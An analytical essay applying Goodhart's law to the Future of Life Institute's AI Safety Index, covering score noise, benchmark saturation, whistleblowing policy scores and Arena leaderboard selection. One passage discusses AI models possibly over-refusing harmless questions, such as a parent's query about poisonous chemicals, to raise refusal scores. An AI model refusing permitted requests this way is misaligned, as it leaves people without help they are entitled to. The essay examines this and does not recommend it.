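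The likely reason is that much of the error repeats between editions. Six reviewers sat on both panels and read similar evidence, so a reviewer who overrated a company in December probably did so again in July, and an error that repeats cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. The error that varies between editions may be as low as 0.18 (0.25 divided by √2), while the total error in any one score could still be 0.4 or more. Small changes in the index are therefore somewhat better evidence than the first calculation implied, but they are evidence of a change in the panel's opinion, which may be wrong in the same way both times.

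Chance is a poor explanation for the drops of more than half a point at xAI and DeepSeek, because the other six changes have a standard deviation of only about 0.14.

### Changes in the panel, the questions and the evidence

Besides random error, changes in how the Future of Life Institute (FLI) arrives at its scores can move them from one edition of its index to the next. Two reviewers left the panel after the Winter 2025 edition, and one joined. If seven reviewers grade a domain and one grades a full letter higher than the person they replaced, the domain score rises by 0.14. If that reviewer is equally generous in every domain, the overall score also rises by 0.14, a larger change than four of the eight companies had between the two editions. Reviewers also choose their own weights for the indicators, so two people who agree on every fact can give different grades.

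Reviewers also disagree when evidence is missing, so a company's grade depends on who is on the panel. The Future of Life Institute reports that in the governance domain, some reviewers found "not much to evaluate" at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted in the companies' favour that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers.

FLI also added two indicators, on serious incidents and military use, to the Current Harms domain, which previously had seven. Meta's grade there fell from D+ to D-, and one reviewer cited a $375 million jury finding over children's safety. Alibaba Cloud's rose from D+ to C-. Readers cannot tell how much of either change comes from the company's conduct and how much from the new indicators. Meta's grade also rests on less evidence than the others, because FLI had no results for Meta's model, Muse Spark, on any of the four sets of safety benchmarks.

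Even an automatic benchmark can contain large errors. One benchmark FLI uses includes BBQ, a multiple-choice test for social prejudice, in which a program counts the answers that exactly match the key. Google DeepMind's model scored 0.00 on BBQ. Guessing would get about a third right, so the program probably did not recognise the form of the model's answers. The model's published average on the benchmark's five tests is 0.87, which matches the mean of the other four. With the zero included, it would be 0.70, close to Mistral's 0.67 at the bottom of the list.

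The clearest case of missing evidence is xAI, which stopped answering FLI's survey in 2026. This could lower its grades directly, because one indicator covers participation, and indirectly, because reviewers use the answers as evidence in other domains. Between the two editions, xAI fell from C to D in Information Sharing and from D to F in Governance and Accountability. A full letter grade in one domain is worth about 0.17 points in the overall score, so these two drops account for roughly 0.33 of the 0.52 points xAI lost.

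The unanswered survey may not explain xAI's fall, because Z.ai answered the survey both times and fell by the same amounts in the same two domains. Reviewers may have become stricter with all the lower-ranked companies. They also gave substantive reasons for marking xAI down, including "gaping holes" in its risk assessment, such as the lack of any data on whether its models can do AI research. Any part of the fall that does come from the unanswered survey is not evidence about whether xAI became less safe.

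A general change in reviewers' strictness is even harder to detect. Seven of the eight companies scored lower in July, and the average change was −0.16. The panel argued that the industry was moving backwards on safety, which would explain the drop, but reviewers who had become more pessimistic would also have given lower scores. Comparing companies does not help, because either cause would lower every score.

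Ordinary technical progress can raise a company's safety scores even if nobody there has worked on safety. Manheim and Garrabrant describe measures with an additional cause that is unrelated to the goal. General ability is such a cause for many safety benchmarks, because a more capable model understands the questions better. Training a larger model may therefore raise the score. FLI includes a group of benchmarks from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, partly because their results correlate only weakly with general ability.

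### When a high score stops meaning the same thing

In extremal Goodhart, the link between score and safety, which has so far held with some noise, fails at unusually high scores. This can happen because people relied on too simple a model of how the score relates to safety, or because the relation changes beyond some point.

An over-simple model can make a rising score misleading. Suppose the true relation between a test score m and safety g is g = m − 0.05m², but researchers have seen only scores from 1 to 3. Safety at scores of 1, 2 and 3 is 0.95, 1.8 and 2.55, which is almost a straight line. A line through the first and last points predicts safety of 8.15 at a score of 10, but the true value is 5, and safety falls as the score rises further. The squared term was too small to notice in the range the researchers had seen. Manheim and Garrabrant give the same explanation for machine learning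 systems that leave out terms with little effect in the observed range.

HELM Safety, a benchmark from Stanford, may be a real example. It combines five tests, including BBQ, of whether a model refuses dangerous requests, resists attempts to trick it and avoids prejudice. At the lower end the scores match the panel's opinion fairly well, since Mistral's model had the lowest score and the company got an F for Current Harms. Near the top they don't:

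| Company | HELM Safety score | Current Harms grade |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | C- |
| OpenAI | 0.97 | C |
| Anthropic | 0.96 | B- |

FLI's reviewers considered passing such benchmarks "basic functionality", and several pointed out that products with strong scores still cause serious harm. Once nearly every model passes, differences in harm come mainly from things the test doesn't measure.

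The table is weak evidence by itself. Three companies would fall into this reversed order by chance one time in six, the scores differ by only 0.01, and the Current Harms grade is also an indicator rather than a count of harms. The reviewers' reasons are stronger evidence than the order.

A change of regime is a different fault, because a model that is correct for the ordinary range fails outside it. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. Beyond that point, damage keeps growing but the reading does not.

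A higher refusal rate may not always mean a safer model. AIR-Bench 2024 consists of 5,694 requests that a model ought to refuse, and the score is the share it does refuse, so a model that refused everything would score a perfect 1.0. While a model still answers many of these requests, more refusals make it safer. Once it refuses almost all of them, a company may be able to gain the last few points only by making the model refuse anything that resembles a dangerous request, including a parent's question about which household chemicals are poisonous.

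The Summer 2026 data contain one possible case. Z.ai's GLM 5.1 had the highest AIR-Bench score of the eight models tested, at 0.94. It also had the lowest score, 0.46, on XSTest, which checks among other things whether a model answers harmless questions that only sound dangerous. The other seven scored between 0.75 and 0.97 on XSTest. But OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.93 on AIR-Bench and 0.94 on XSTest, so a model can have a high refusal rate and still answer harmless questions. GLM 5.1 also had the lowest score on a set of plainly dangerous requests, which would be odd if it refuses too much. And Chinese regulations include requirements on refusals, so Z.ai may have had reasons unrelated to benchmarks to raise them. Until somebody examines the refusals, this change of regime is best treated as hypothetical.

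### How often very large errors occur

Two measures can have the same typical error and still differ greatly at the highest scores, where the frequency of very large errors matters most. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, analyze this for a measure M that equals the goal G plus an error. They call the effect weak when pushing the measure further is useless for the goal, and strong when it is harmful.

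A calculation shows why the type of error matters. It starts with equal numbers of careful companies (G = 1) and careless ones (G = 0) and admits only those whose score exceeds a bar. The table gives the number of careful companies admitted for every careless one.

| Type of error | Bar at 3 | Bar at 5 | Bar at 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (standard deviation 1) | 17 | 110 | 40,000 |
| Exponential (mean 1) | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
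| Power law (chance of an error above x is x^−2.5) | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.3 |

If the errors in scores are normally distributed, very large errors are so rare that a careless company almost never passes a high threshold. If the errors are exponentially distributed, raising the threshold removes the same proportion of careful and careless companies, so the scores of those that pass keep rising but the companies are no safer. If the errors follow a power law, enormous errors are uncommon but do occur, and only a company with one can pass a very high threshold. Such an error lets a careless company pass almost as easily as a careful one, so strict selection produces a less safe group than moderate selection.

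El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove corresponding results for goals that vary continuously. When the goal has an upper limit and the error is exponential, the average goal among the top scorers rises and then levels off, which is the weak effect. If the error instead follows a power law, the average rises and then falls back towards that of the unselected group, which is the strong effect. With normal error, they find only a "very weak" effect. The correlation between score and goal among the top scorers goes to zero, but extremely slowly.

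Normal error is less harmful than the fading correlation suggests. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) shows that the goal keeps rising with the score even as the correlation among the top scorers disappears, provided that the goal varies more than the error. This is the paper's benign case. For independent errors, its formula for the goal's gain per point of score is Var(G)/(Var(G) + Var(error)). With the figures assumed for the index, this is 0.48/0.64, or 0.75, the same factor that reduced Anthropic's score to 2.31.

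The error can also depend on the goal. If careful companies tend to understate their safety and careless ones to overstate theirs, the error and the goal have a negative covariance. With a covariance of −0.05, and the same spread of scores and the same error as before, each point of score corresponds to 0.83 points of safety and Anthropic's estimate rises to 2.42. If safer companies also present themselves better, with a covariance of +0.05, each point of score corresponds to 0.67 points of safety and the estimate is 2.20. The sign of the covariance matters about as much as a moderate change in the amount of noise.

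A modest misunderstanding can cause errors large enough for the strong effect. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a system that recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards what it has shown them. The designers' measure underestimated the drift. Across 100,000 candidate systems, the measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the true goal, which most people would consider good. The candidate with the highest measure scored 986 on the goal, compared with 56,539 for the best candidate.

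### What the highest-ranked companies can claim

The index's grades run from 0 to 4.3, which limits how large a reviewer's error can be. If safety means only the grade an ideal panel would give on the same scale, the benign case is the right model, and the highest-ranked company is probably the safest of the nine, though by a smaller margin than the scores show. Differences between groups of companies are more reliable than differences within them. If the error of a difference between two scores is 0.57, the 1.13-point lead of Google DeepMind, in third place, over Z.ai, in fifth, is about twice that error, while Anthropic leads Google DeepMind by only 0.65 points.

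El-Mhamdi and Hoang offer a rule of thumb for errors with thick tails: select no smaller a fraction of candidates than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation between measure and goal. With a correlation of 0.9, the smallest justified selection is the top 49%. With the assumed reliability of 0.75, ρ is 0.87 and the fraction is 58%, or about five of the nine companies. They derived the rule for small errors and many candidates, so it is only a rough guide here, but it would give no basis for singling out the top-scoring company.

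Thick tails become a serious possibility if safety means the harm that a company will eventually cause, because harm has no limit comparable to the F at the bottom of the index. El-Mhamdi and Hoang point out that when the measure stays within ordinary bounds and the goal can collapse, the largest errors are the worst outcomes. A company that scored 2.66 and then lost control of a dangerous model would have an error far larger than any in the calculations for the index. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this part of their argument speculative because their theorems assume that the error is independent of the goal, and here the error would depend on the goal.

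There is also some reason to expect the worst errors near the top of the ranking. The four highest-scoring companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) are also the four that FLI describes as racing hardest towards the capability frontier. Any link between safety and careful documents or good test results was observed in weaker systems. FLI notes that models have saturated some of the benchmarks meant to measure their most dangerous capabilities, so a good result on an older test is weaker evidence about these companies' newest models than it was about earlier ones. This doesn't show that the lower-ranked companies are safer, since they publish less and several release the full weights of their best models. But a C+ is compatible with a much wider range of outcomes than you would guess from the gap between a C+ and a C.

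## Moving the indicator without moving its cause

Luck, a new panel or a saturated test can mislead outsiders even if nobody tries to change a score. When somebody does try, the score may also rise without safety improving. Suppose careful companies tend to publish long safety reports. An outsider who picks companies with long reports will mostly pick careful ones, but persuading a careless company to write a long report doesn't make it careful. This problem is called causal Goodhart. *Goodhart Taxonomy* gives the example of someone who notices that basketball players are tall and takes up basketball in order to grow. Its test for causal Goodhart is whether the problem occurs when you raise the score but not when you only choose cases where the score is already high.

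### Three routes to a higher score

Manheim and Garrabrant describe three cases. In the diagrams below, an arrow means "causes" and bold type marks what somebody changes.

| Case | Diagram | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shared cause | safety ← **general ability** → test score | A company trains a more capable model |
| Intermediary | safety → **written records** → grade | A company rewrites its records to look thorough |
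| Direct manipulation | safety → **grade** | A company ticks a box that earns credit |

In the shared-cause case, safety may really improve. Suppose more capable models score higher on a safety test and also behave more safely, because they understand instructions better. If capability has a variance of 4 across models, and the other influences on score and safety are unrelated and each have a variance of 1, the correlation between score and safety is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. Then every company trains its models to about the same high level, and the variance of capability falls to 0.25. The correlation drops to 0.25/1.25 = 0.2, and it would be zero if all the models were equally capable. Every model may be safer than before, but buyers can now learn very little from the test about which one is safest.

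Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who trains pupils in general test-taking skills. The pupils' scores on two tests will then probably agree less than before. Conversely, as long as ability varies widely among models, scores on two safety tests can agree simply because both reflect ability, so their agreement is weak evidence that either test measures safety.

In the intermediary case, the company changes something that lies between its safety and its grade. Careful model testing usually produces detailed records, which raters read. If the company hires a writer to add detail, its grade can rise while its testing stays the same. If every company used the same template, the records would no longer distinguish careful companies from careless ones.

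Direct manipulation changes the indicator without changing its cause or the records behind it. It can be dishonest, as when a company reports a test result it never obtained, or open, as when a company answers a questionnaire because raters give credit for answering.

Manheim and Garrabrant's paper limits causal Goodhart to interventions by the regulator, meaning whoever uses the measure to steer the system. When the people being judged make the same moves in response to an incentive, the paper calls this a cobra effect and classifies it as adversarial Goodhart. The name comes from a story, possibly untrue, that British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the reward. Garrabrant's original essay doesn't make this distinction and includes anyone who raises the measure in a way that bypasses the goal. AI companies, rather than their raters, make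 most of the changes that affect their grades, so causal Goodhart below means anyone raising the score in a way that bypasses the goal, whether or not they intend to mislead.

### General ability and safety benchmarks

AI companies train more capable models anyway, so general ability is the shared cause that matters most for safety benchmarks. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) named the resulting problem, that a company can present a gain in ability as a gain in safety. They collected the results of dozens of language models on tests of general ability and combined them into one number per model, the first principal component, which is the weighted sum that captures as much as possible of the variation between models. They then checked how closely the models' order by this number matched their order on a range of safety tests.

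Many of the safety tests, including well-known tests of truthfulness and ethical judgement, ranked the models much as the ability tests did. Scores on many of them also rose with the computing power used in training. Scores on some tests of social bias, and of whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, were largely unrelated to ability. On tests of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models scored as less safe because they knew more. Ren and colleagues concluded that safety researchers should aim at goals they can separate from general progress in ability.

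These correlations are out of date, because companies have since replaced the models several times and the choice of benchmarks has changed. In Summer 2025 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) used two Stanford benchmarks, the trustworthiness benchmark TrustLLM, and two tests of resistance to attack. By Summer 2026 FLI had dropped the two attack tests and added the group of benchmarks from the Center for AI Safety, where several of Ren's co-authors worked. Those benchmarks depend less on ability and include tests of calibration, honesty under pressure, and suitable refusals.

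General ability also explains less of the difference among top scores on some older tests than it once might have. The model with the highest AIR-Bench score came from Z.ai, not from one of the four companies pushing hardest to build the most capable models. But this comparison covers only eight models, most of them already good at refusing, so it doesn't show that ability has stopped mattering across the wider range of models that Ren and colleagues studied.

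Even when greater ability does make a model safer, the safety index did not cause the improvement, because the company would have trained the larger model anyway.

### Whistleblowing policies from 2025 to 2026

Ability complicates the benchmarks, but most of FLI's indicators concern documents and practices, where a company can change the evidence directly. Whistleblowing is the best case for studying this because FLI scores both companies' written policies and what happens to employees who speak up. Staff are often the first to notice a skipped test or dangerous behaviour in a model, but may keep quiet if they expect to lose their jobs.

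Three of the four indicators in FLI's Governance and Accountability domain concern whistleblowing. They cover how much of its whistleblowing policy a company has made public, the quality of that policy, and the company's record. If a reviewer weighted all four indicators equally, the two about the policy would together count twice as much as the one about the company's record.

FLI's staff score quality by rating 29 features of a good policy from 0 to 10. Most of the features come from international standards, such as ISO 37002 and the EU's whistleblowing directive, and FLI added some specific to AI, such as protection for an employee who reports that the company has broken its own safety framework. The features fall into five groups, and the overall score is the average of the group averages. FLI gives a zero to any feature it finds no information on.

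| Company | Policy public in Summer 2025? | Policy public in Summer 2026? | Quality, 2025 | Quality, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | in part | yes | 2.4 | 5.7 |
| OpenAI | yes | yes | 3.6 | 5.4 |
| Google DeepMind | in part | in part, with more in the survey | 1.5 | 5.6 |
| Meta | in part | in part, with more in the survey | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| xAI | survey answers only | earlier survey answers only | 2.3 | 1.0 |

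DeepSeek and Z.ai scored zero in both years. Alibaba Cloud and Mistral, which FLI did not grade in Summer 2025, scored 0.5 in 2026.

Google DeepMind's score almost quadrupled although it still has no public whistleblowing policy. It did not answer FLI's survey in Summer 2025, so FLI relied mainly on the code of conduct of Google's parent company. In 2026 it answered, and its score on the AI-specific features rose from 0.5 to 9. Google may have added those protections in the meantime, or its staff may have had them all along while FLI recorded zeros for lack of information. FLI learns about the policy through the survey answers, so the score would rise in either case.

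Changes in the scores for single features also make comparisons between the years unreliable. For a system that lets an anonymous employee and the investigators write to each other, FLI gave OpenAI 10, Meta 9 and Google 5 in 2025. In 2026 all three got zero. By then California's SB 53 required large AI developers to offer an anonymous internal channel. It seems more likely that FLI's staff judged the feature more strictly, or from different documents, than that three companies abolished anonymous reporting just as the law began to require it. xAI's score for exempting safety concerns from non-disparagement agreements (promises not to criticise the company) also fell from 10 to 0, with no sign that xAI had changed its rules.

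The domain grades are no easier to interpret. Between the two summers, Anthropic's grade for governance fell from A- to B, even though it had published its policy. OpenAI rose from C- to C, Google DeepMind from D to C- and Meta from D- to D+. In Summer 2025 the domain also included lobbying on AI regulation, for which the panel praised Anthropic and marked down the other three. By 2026 FLI had moved that subject to Information Sharing. That move alone could lower Anthropic's governance grade and raise the others, so the changes don't necessarily show that the other three were catching up.

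### When the record does not match the policy

In 2026 the reviewers found that the whistleblowing records at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba were "not consistent with" the companies' policies. The evidence the Future of Life Institute gave the reviewers varied widely in strength.

- OpenAI fired an executive in January 2026 after she had opposed a planned erotica feature in ChatGPT. The company gave sexual discrimination as the reason.
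- A DeepMind engineer told a British employment tribunal that Google had dismissed him unfairly after he protested against its military AI work for Israel. Google disputes his account.
- Meta obtained an emergency arbitration ruling that stops a former policy director from promoting her memoir or disparaging the company, at a cost of $50,000 per breach.
- Alibaba dismissed an employee in 2021 after she had publicly accused her manager and a client of sexual assault. It said that she had spread false information.

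Meta's case shows how an average can hide the feature that matters. Its policy scored 4.7 overall in 2026, with 10 out of 10 for an outside reporting service and for offering several ways to report. But it scored zero for exempting safety concerns from non-disparagement agreements, and Meta has enforced such an agreement. A good hotline may be little help to an employee who has signed one.

These cases may not show that the policies don't work. Several of them predate the policies or have little to do with AI safety. Alibaba's case is five years old, and the memoir is about Facebook. The evidence for Google and Meta covers all staff at both companies, not only their AI staff, so there are many more people who might complain and more journalists watching. Some complaints also fail. A British judge dismissed all three claims of a Google sales employee who said the company had retaliated against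 her for whistleblowing.

A lack of reported retaliation is also weak evidence. FLI found no reported retaliation since Summer 2025 at Anthropic, whose policy scored highest, but it also found none at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral, whose policies scored between 0 and 0.5. Employees at these companies may have had nothing to report, or may have been too afraid to speak up.

### Can a published policy make reporting safer?

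A published policy can plausibly change what happens inside a company. Employees learn where to report and which kinds of retaliation the company forbids, and they can hold their managers to it. SB 53 adds legal protection for employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk.

Publication also makes it harder to hide bad terms. In May 2024 Vox revealed that OpenAI's exit papers let the company cancel the vested equity (shares already earned) of former employees who disparaged it. OpenAI removed the clauses and said it had never used them. Anthropic had also put non-disparagement clauses in its severance agreements. In 2024 one of its co-founders acknowledged this, said the company was removing them, and promised not to enforce them against people who raised safety concerns. Both companies changed terms that affect what employees dare to say, and OpenAI did so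 because outsiders had read the terms. This is the best evidence in the index that openness makes reporting safer, but it comes from a leak and an admission, and neither company had published a policy and then found that more of its staff spoke up.

There is good reason to doubt that publishing a whistleblowing policy achieves much by itself. In Summer 2025, OpenAI was the only company that had published its full policy, and it also had one of the longest lists of disputes with departing staff. So when FLI encouraged other companies to publish theirs, outsiders had no evidence from the AI industry that published policies and safe reporting went together. FLI was assuming that a link known from other safety-critical industries would also hold in AI.

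The policies are also weakest on the features that would show whether they work. In 2026 all nine companies scored zero for watching for retaliation after an investigation ends and for measuring how well the system performs. Anthropic's policy scored zero for a separate channel for complaints about senior executives and for protecting employees who go to the press after other channels have failed. Since that policy is public, missing information is unlikely to explain these zeros. An employee worried about a decision by the chief executive would get less help from the policy than its overall score suggests.

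The companies could settle much of this argument by publishing whistleblowing statistics and staff survey results. FLI points out that Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens publish whistleblowing statistics every year. It also counts as good practice an anonymous staff survey in which at least 70% agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear, but its evidence lists no such survey for any of the nine companies. Until they publish such data, the rise in policy scores is good evidence that companies have written or disclosed better policies, but weak evidence that employees are safer when they speak up. I expect a small real effect at Anthropic and OpenAI, where staff and courts can read the text, and I give Google's larger rise in score less weight.

 

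### Credit for answering and signing

Half of the ten indicators in FLI's Information Sharing domain record whether a company cooperated with somebody else's scheme. FLI checks whether it

- reported under the G7's Hiroshima AI Process, a voluntary questionnaire on safety practices
- signed the EU's Code of Practice
- signed the Seoul commitments
- answered FLI's survey
- endorsed the October 2025 statement on superintelligence.

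A company can meet any of these indicators by direct manipulation, since each records only a signature or a submitted form. The test of real improvement is whether signing or submitting leads to anything else.

It is fairly clear how the Hiroshima questionnaire could improve safety. Companies answer questions in seven areas, and the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, publishes the answers in full, so staff have to find out what the company does and critics can check it. Signing a code or a pledge improves safety only through what the company does afterwards. The superintelligence statement has the weakest link to safety, because no single signatory can bring about the ban it calls for and signing does not oblige a company to change its own work. Z.ai's chief executive signed it, but the company still has no published safety framework and received an F for Existential Safety.

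The answers companies give in FLI's survey are useful. OpenAI, for example, stated that it has no written requirement to notify any outside body of a serious incident, which no company would publish to win praise. The questions may also prompt companies to act. Meta told FLI in 2026 that it was developing a way for staff to report AI risks, though SB 53 is at least as likely a reason. But companies get credit for submitting the survey whatever they answer. Z.ai skipped the whole section on whistleblowing, and FLI still recorded its response as submitted.

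The five companies that answered in 2026 hold the first five places in the ranking. If answering had nothing to do with rank, the chance of this would be 1 in 126. In July 2025 the three that answered came second, fourth and sixth of seven, so the pattern is new. Careful companies may have become more willing to answer, but answering can also raise a company's scores, as Google's whistleblowing result shows. The ranking therefore can't confirm that cooperative companies are safer.

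Reviewers apparently gave very little weight to signatures and submitted forms. Z.ai met three of the five cooperation indicators and Alibaba Cloud met none, yet both received a D for Information Sharing. Mistral met two and DeepSeek met none, and both received a D-. A company that wants a better grade from this panel gains more by giving informative answers than by signing, but a better grade would not show that those answers are true.

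## Companies that know how they will be judged

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) keeps its indicators largely stable so that readers can follow each company over time. A company can therefore work out most of what FLI will score next before deciding what to do. This helps companies that only want a better grade as much as those that want to become safer.

Manheim and Garrabrant use the term "adversarial Goodhart" for cases where someone whose aims differ from the rater's breaks the link between the measure and the goal. They separate these cases by whether the rater offers a reward. Without a reward, the company keeps its own aims and exploits the rater's choice of measure, whereas a reward makes a good score one of the company's aims.

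### Choosing after the rater has chosen

Their model of Campbell's law covers the case without a reward. It has two equations:

M_R = G_R + X

M_A = G_A · X

R stands for the rater and A for the agent, here the company. G_R is the rater's goal, which is safety, and M_R is the rater's score. X is anything other than safety that raises the score. When luck inflates a score, X is random noise, but here the company can see X and choose it. G_A is the company's own goal, and M_A is the measure it uses to choose among its options once it knows how the rater will score them.

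Let X be visible safety activity that makes no model safer, such as panel discussions and blog posts about responsibility. Suppose a company has eight plans for launching a model. Each plan has a real safety of 1 or 3, a speed (the company's own goal) of 1 or 3, and a level of X one unit above or below the usual amount. Every combination occurs once, so each row of the table covers two plans, one slow and one fast.

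| Real safety (G_R) | Visible activity (X) | Rater's score (M_R) | Company's score (M_A), slow plan | Company's score (M_A), fast plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −3 |
| 3 | −1 | 2 | −1 | −3 |
| 1 | +1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | +1 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

The rater approves every plan that scores at least 2. If the company chose at random, this rule would do some good, because the six approved plans have an average safety of 2.33, compared with 2 for all eight. But the company first narrows its choice to the two plans it scores highest, at 3, which are fast and have plenty of visible activity. Both pass, and their average safety is 2, so the rating has not improved safety even though every plan the company put forward met the standard. The company only had to ignore safety when choosing for this to happen, without disliking safety or breaking a rule.

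Over all eight plans, the correlation between the company's speed and its own yardstick, M_A, is zero, because extra speed raises M_A when X is +1 and lowers it when X is −1. Among the six approved plans the correlation is 0.16, and among the plans that score 4 it is 1. So a yardstick that is useless to the company by itself becomes useful once the rater starts approving plans. Manheim and Garrabrant make this point for any normally distributed X, but the correlation over all plans is zero only if X averages zero, as it does here.

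A stricter rater would do better in this example, because a pass mark of 4 lets through only the safer of the company's two favourite plans. But this works only while the company can't produce more visible activity. If it raises X from 1 to 3, the less safe plan also scores 4.

### When the reward becomes an aim

Manheim and Garrabrant describe the effect of a reward with one more equation, in which the company's new goal is its old goal plus the rater's score:

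G_A(new) = G_A(old) + M_R

In the cobra effect, the company looks for something that affects its score but that the rater ignored, perhaps because it hardly varied before there was a reward, and changes it. In the next example, the rater ignored how polished the company's safety report is, and the company's original goal is profit. A polished report costs 1 unit of profit and adds 3 points to the score, while real testing costs 6 units and adds 5 points.

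| Choice | Profit | Score | Profit + score | Profit + 2 × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Polished report | 9 | 3 | 12 | 15 |
| Real testing | 4 | 5 | 9 | 14 |
| Both | 3 | 8 | 11 | 19 |

Before the reward, the company neither tests nor polishes its report. With the reward, it only polishes the report. If the score counts double, its best choice is to do both, so a stronger incentive leads to real testing, but the score overstates that testing by 3 points. In practice, a stronger incentive would also encourage more elaborate ways of looking good, which the table leaves out.

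The cobra effect is well documented outside AI. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) summarises a study of England's health service in the 2000s, when the government set targets for waiting times in emergency departments. Some hospitals cancelled scheduled operations to free staff for the emergency department, left patients queuing in ambulances, or put stretchers in hallways and counted them as beds. According to official figures, 90% of patients saw someone within four hours, but when researchers asked patients, 69% said they had.

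The study also notes that under Soviet production targets, a wise director met 105% of the plan but never 125%, because a very good year would raise the next year's target. FLI's reviewers grade against an absolute standard, which weakens the motive to hold back, but if a company discloses far more than its rivals, reviewers may still come to expect it.

A company can also respond to a reward without changing anything it makes, by picking whatever scores best from what it already has. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a non-causal cobra effect, and AI companies have had the chance to do it on a large scale.

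### Private tests on the Arena leaderboard

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is the public leaderboard that FLI consults when choosing which companies to grade. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The Bradley–Terry statistical model turns the votes into scores, adjusting for the strength of each model's opponents. Arena ranks models by user preference, not safety. According to *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025), users pick the response they find more helpful, and somebody who asks for dangerous instructions may well prefer the dangerous response for that reason. Arena matters here because it shows how AI companies, several of which FLI grades, behave towards a public measure they care about.

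*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) combined records of about two million comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. It found that some companies could test several unreleased versions of a model at once, under cover names, and publish a score only for the version they released. In comparisons sampled on the site between January and March 2025, it counted 10 private versions from Google and 27 from Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models. Including Arena's separate leaderboard for models that interpret images, Meta had 43. The paper found none from university laboratories.

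A company can raise its score by testing many versions of a model and reporting the best, even if all of them are equally good. In a trial by Singh and colleagues, the margin of error on a small model's score was about 21 points either way, a standard error of about 11. With that much error, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average, through the same luck that inflates the top of any ranking.

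The researchers, most of whom work at the AI company Cohere, tried this on the live site. Without telling Arena, they submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. The team also simulated the practice and found bigger gains, but the paper puts them at about 50 points for 20 versions in one passage and about 100 points for ten in another, which is inconsistent.

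Arena disputed much of this. It objected that the spread of scores in the simulation was arbitrary. It said the gain in practice is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and shrinks as new votes arrive. It attributed the gap between the identical copies to ordinary noise. It also wrote that any company may test as many versions as Arena has capacity for, under a policy public since March 2024, and that helping companies find their best model is good.

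Arena is right that the 17-point gap is noise, since two identical copies with such margins will often differ by that much. But a company that may keep the higher of two noisy scores will keep the lucky one, so the noise ends up on the leaderboard. Arena's figure for the size of this effect is more believable than 50 or 100 points. The error also shrinks as new votes come in. If the first 3,000 votes overstate a score by 11 points, 3,000 more cut the error to about 5.5, and 27,000 more cut it to about 1. Arena said it would mark a score as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had come in if the company had tested more than ten versions in parallel. Counting only votes cast after release would remove the effect of picking the lucky score immediately.

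Larger gains must come from real differences between versions. The 38-point gap between Cohere's two larger versions is about twice the expected error in such a difference, so it is probably real. Whether choosing the higher-scoring version counts as gaming depends on the goal. If the goal is to please Arena's voters, the choice is an improvement, as Arena says. But if readers take the ranking as a guide to general quality, the company may have improved only its rank.

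Meta's Llama 4 model Maverick rose to second place on Arena in April 2025, but users found it worse than its rank suggested. The news report *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* said this may have been because the version on Arena was "optimized for conversationality" and differed slightly from the one users could get.

Companies also receive the requests that Arena visitors send to their models, and they can train on them. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 models with public weights together received less than a third. When the researchers raised the proportion of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena requests, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model gained little on other tasks. Arena replied that ArenaHard has only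 500 questions and uses a language model instead of people as the judge. Singh and colleagues cite a correlation of 98.6% between ArenaHard and Arena's own scores, but that correlation may hold across ordinary models and fail for a model trained on this kind of question.

There are two reasons for caution about *The Leaderboard Illusion*. Some of its researchers work at Cohere, which competes on Arena, as the paper acknowledges, though others are at Princeton, Stanford and MIT, and the machine learning conference NeurIPS published the paper in 2025. More importantly, the researchers never saw the private scores. They can show that Meta tested 27 versions, but they can't show that it released the one with the highest score. Arena's rules did allow a company to do that, and the software developer Simon Willison complained that Arena's first public reply didn't address this. Arena had stressed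 that it publishes only the score of the model a company releases, but the company decides which model that is.

### What companies control in safety testing

Safety tests offer similar opportunities, because the company usually decides who tests a model, when, and what the public is told. The table separates what FLI documented in 2026 from what these arrangements would allow companies to do.

| The company's choice | Documented in FLI's 2026 index | Possible, but not shown |
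|---|---|---|
| Who tests, and for what pay | OpenAI offers payment to all its outside testers, though some decline. Google DeepMind pays its testers. Both say that payment never depends on the results. | Hiring lenient testers and dropping strict ones |
| When testing happens | OpenAI's outside tests finished after broad internal use had begun. | Delaying tests so that staff can use a risky model sooner |
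| What the public hears | OpenAI and Google DeepMind have the final say over what their own reports include about outside tests. | Leaving out or softening the worst finding |
| Which version testers see | Google DeepMind made very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after its last safety tests, and the model card didn't mention them. | Releasing a version less safe than the one tested |

FLI's reviewers criticised the payments as a limit on the testers' independence, but not all testers are paid. OpenAI listed three testers with no financial ties to it, which were the British and American governments' AI testing institutes and METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do on their own. OpenAI gives all its testers free use of its models for the work. Somebody has to pay for testing, and specialists who charge for their time are not necessarily lenient.

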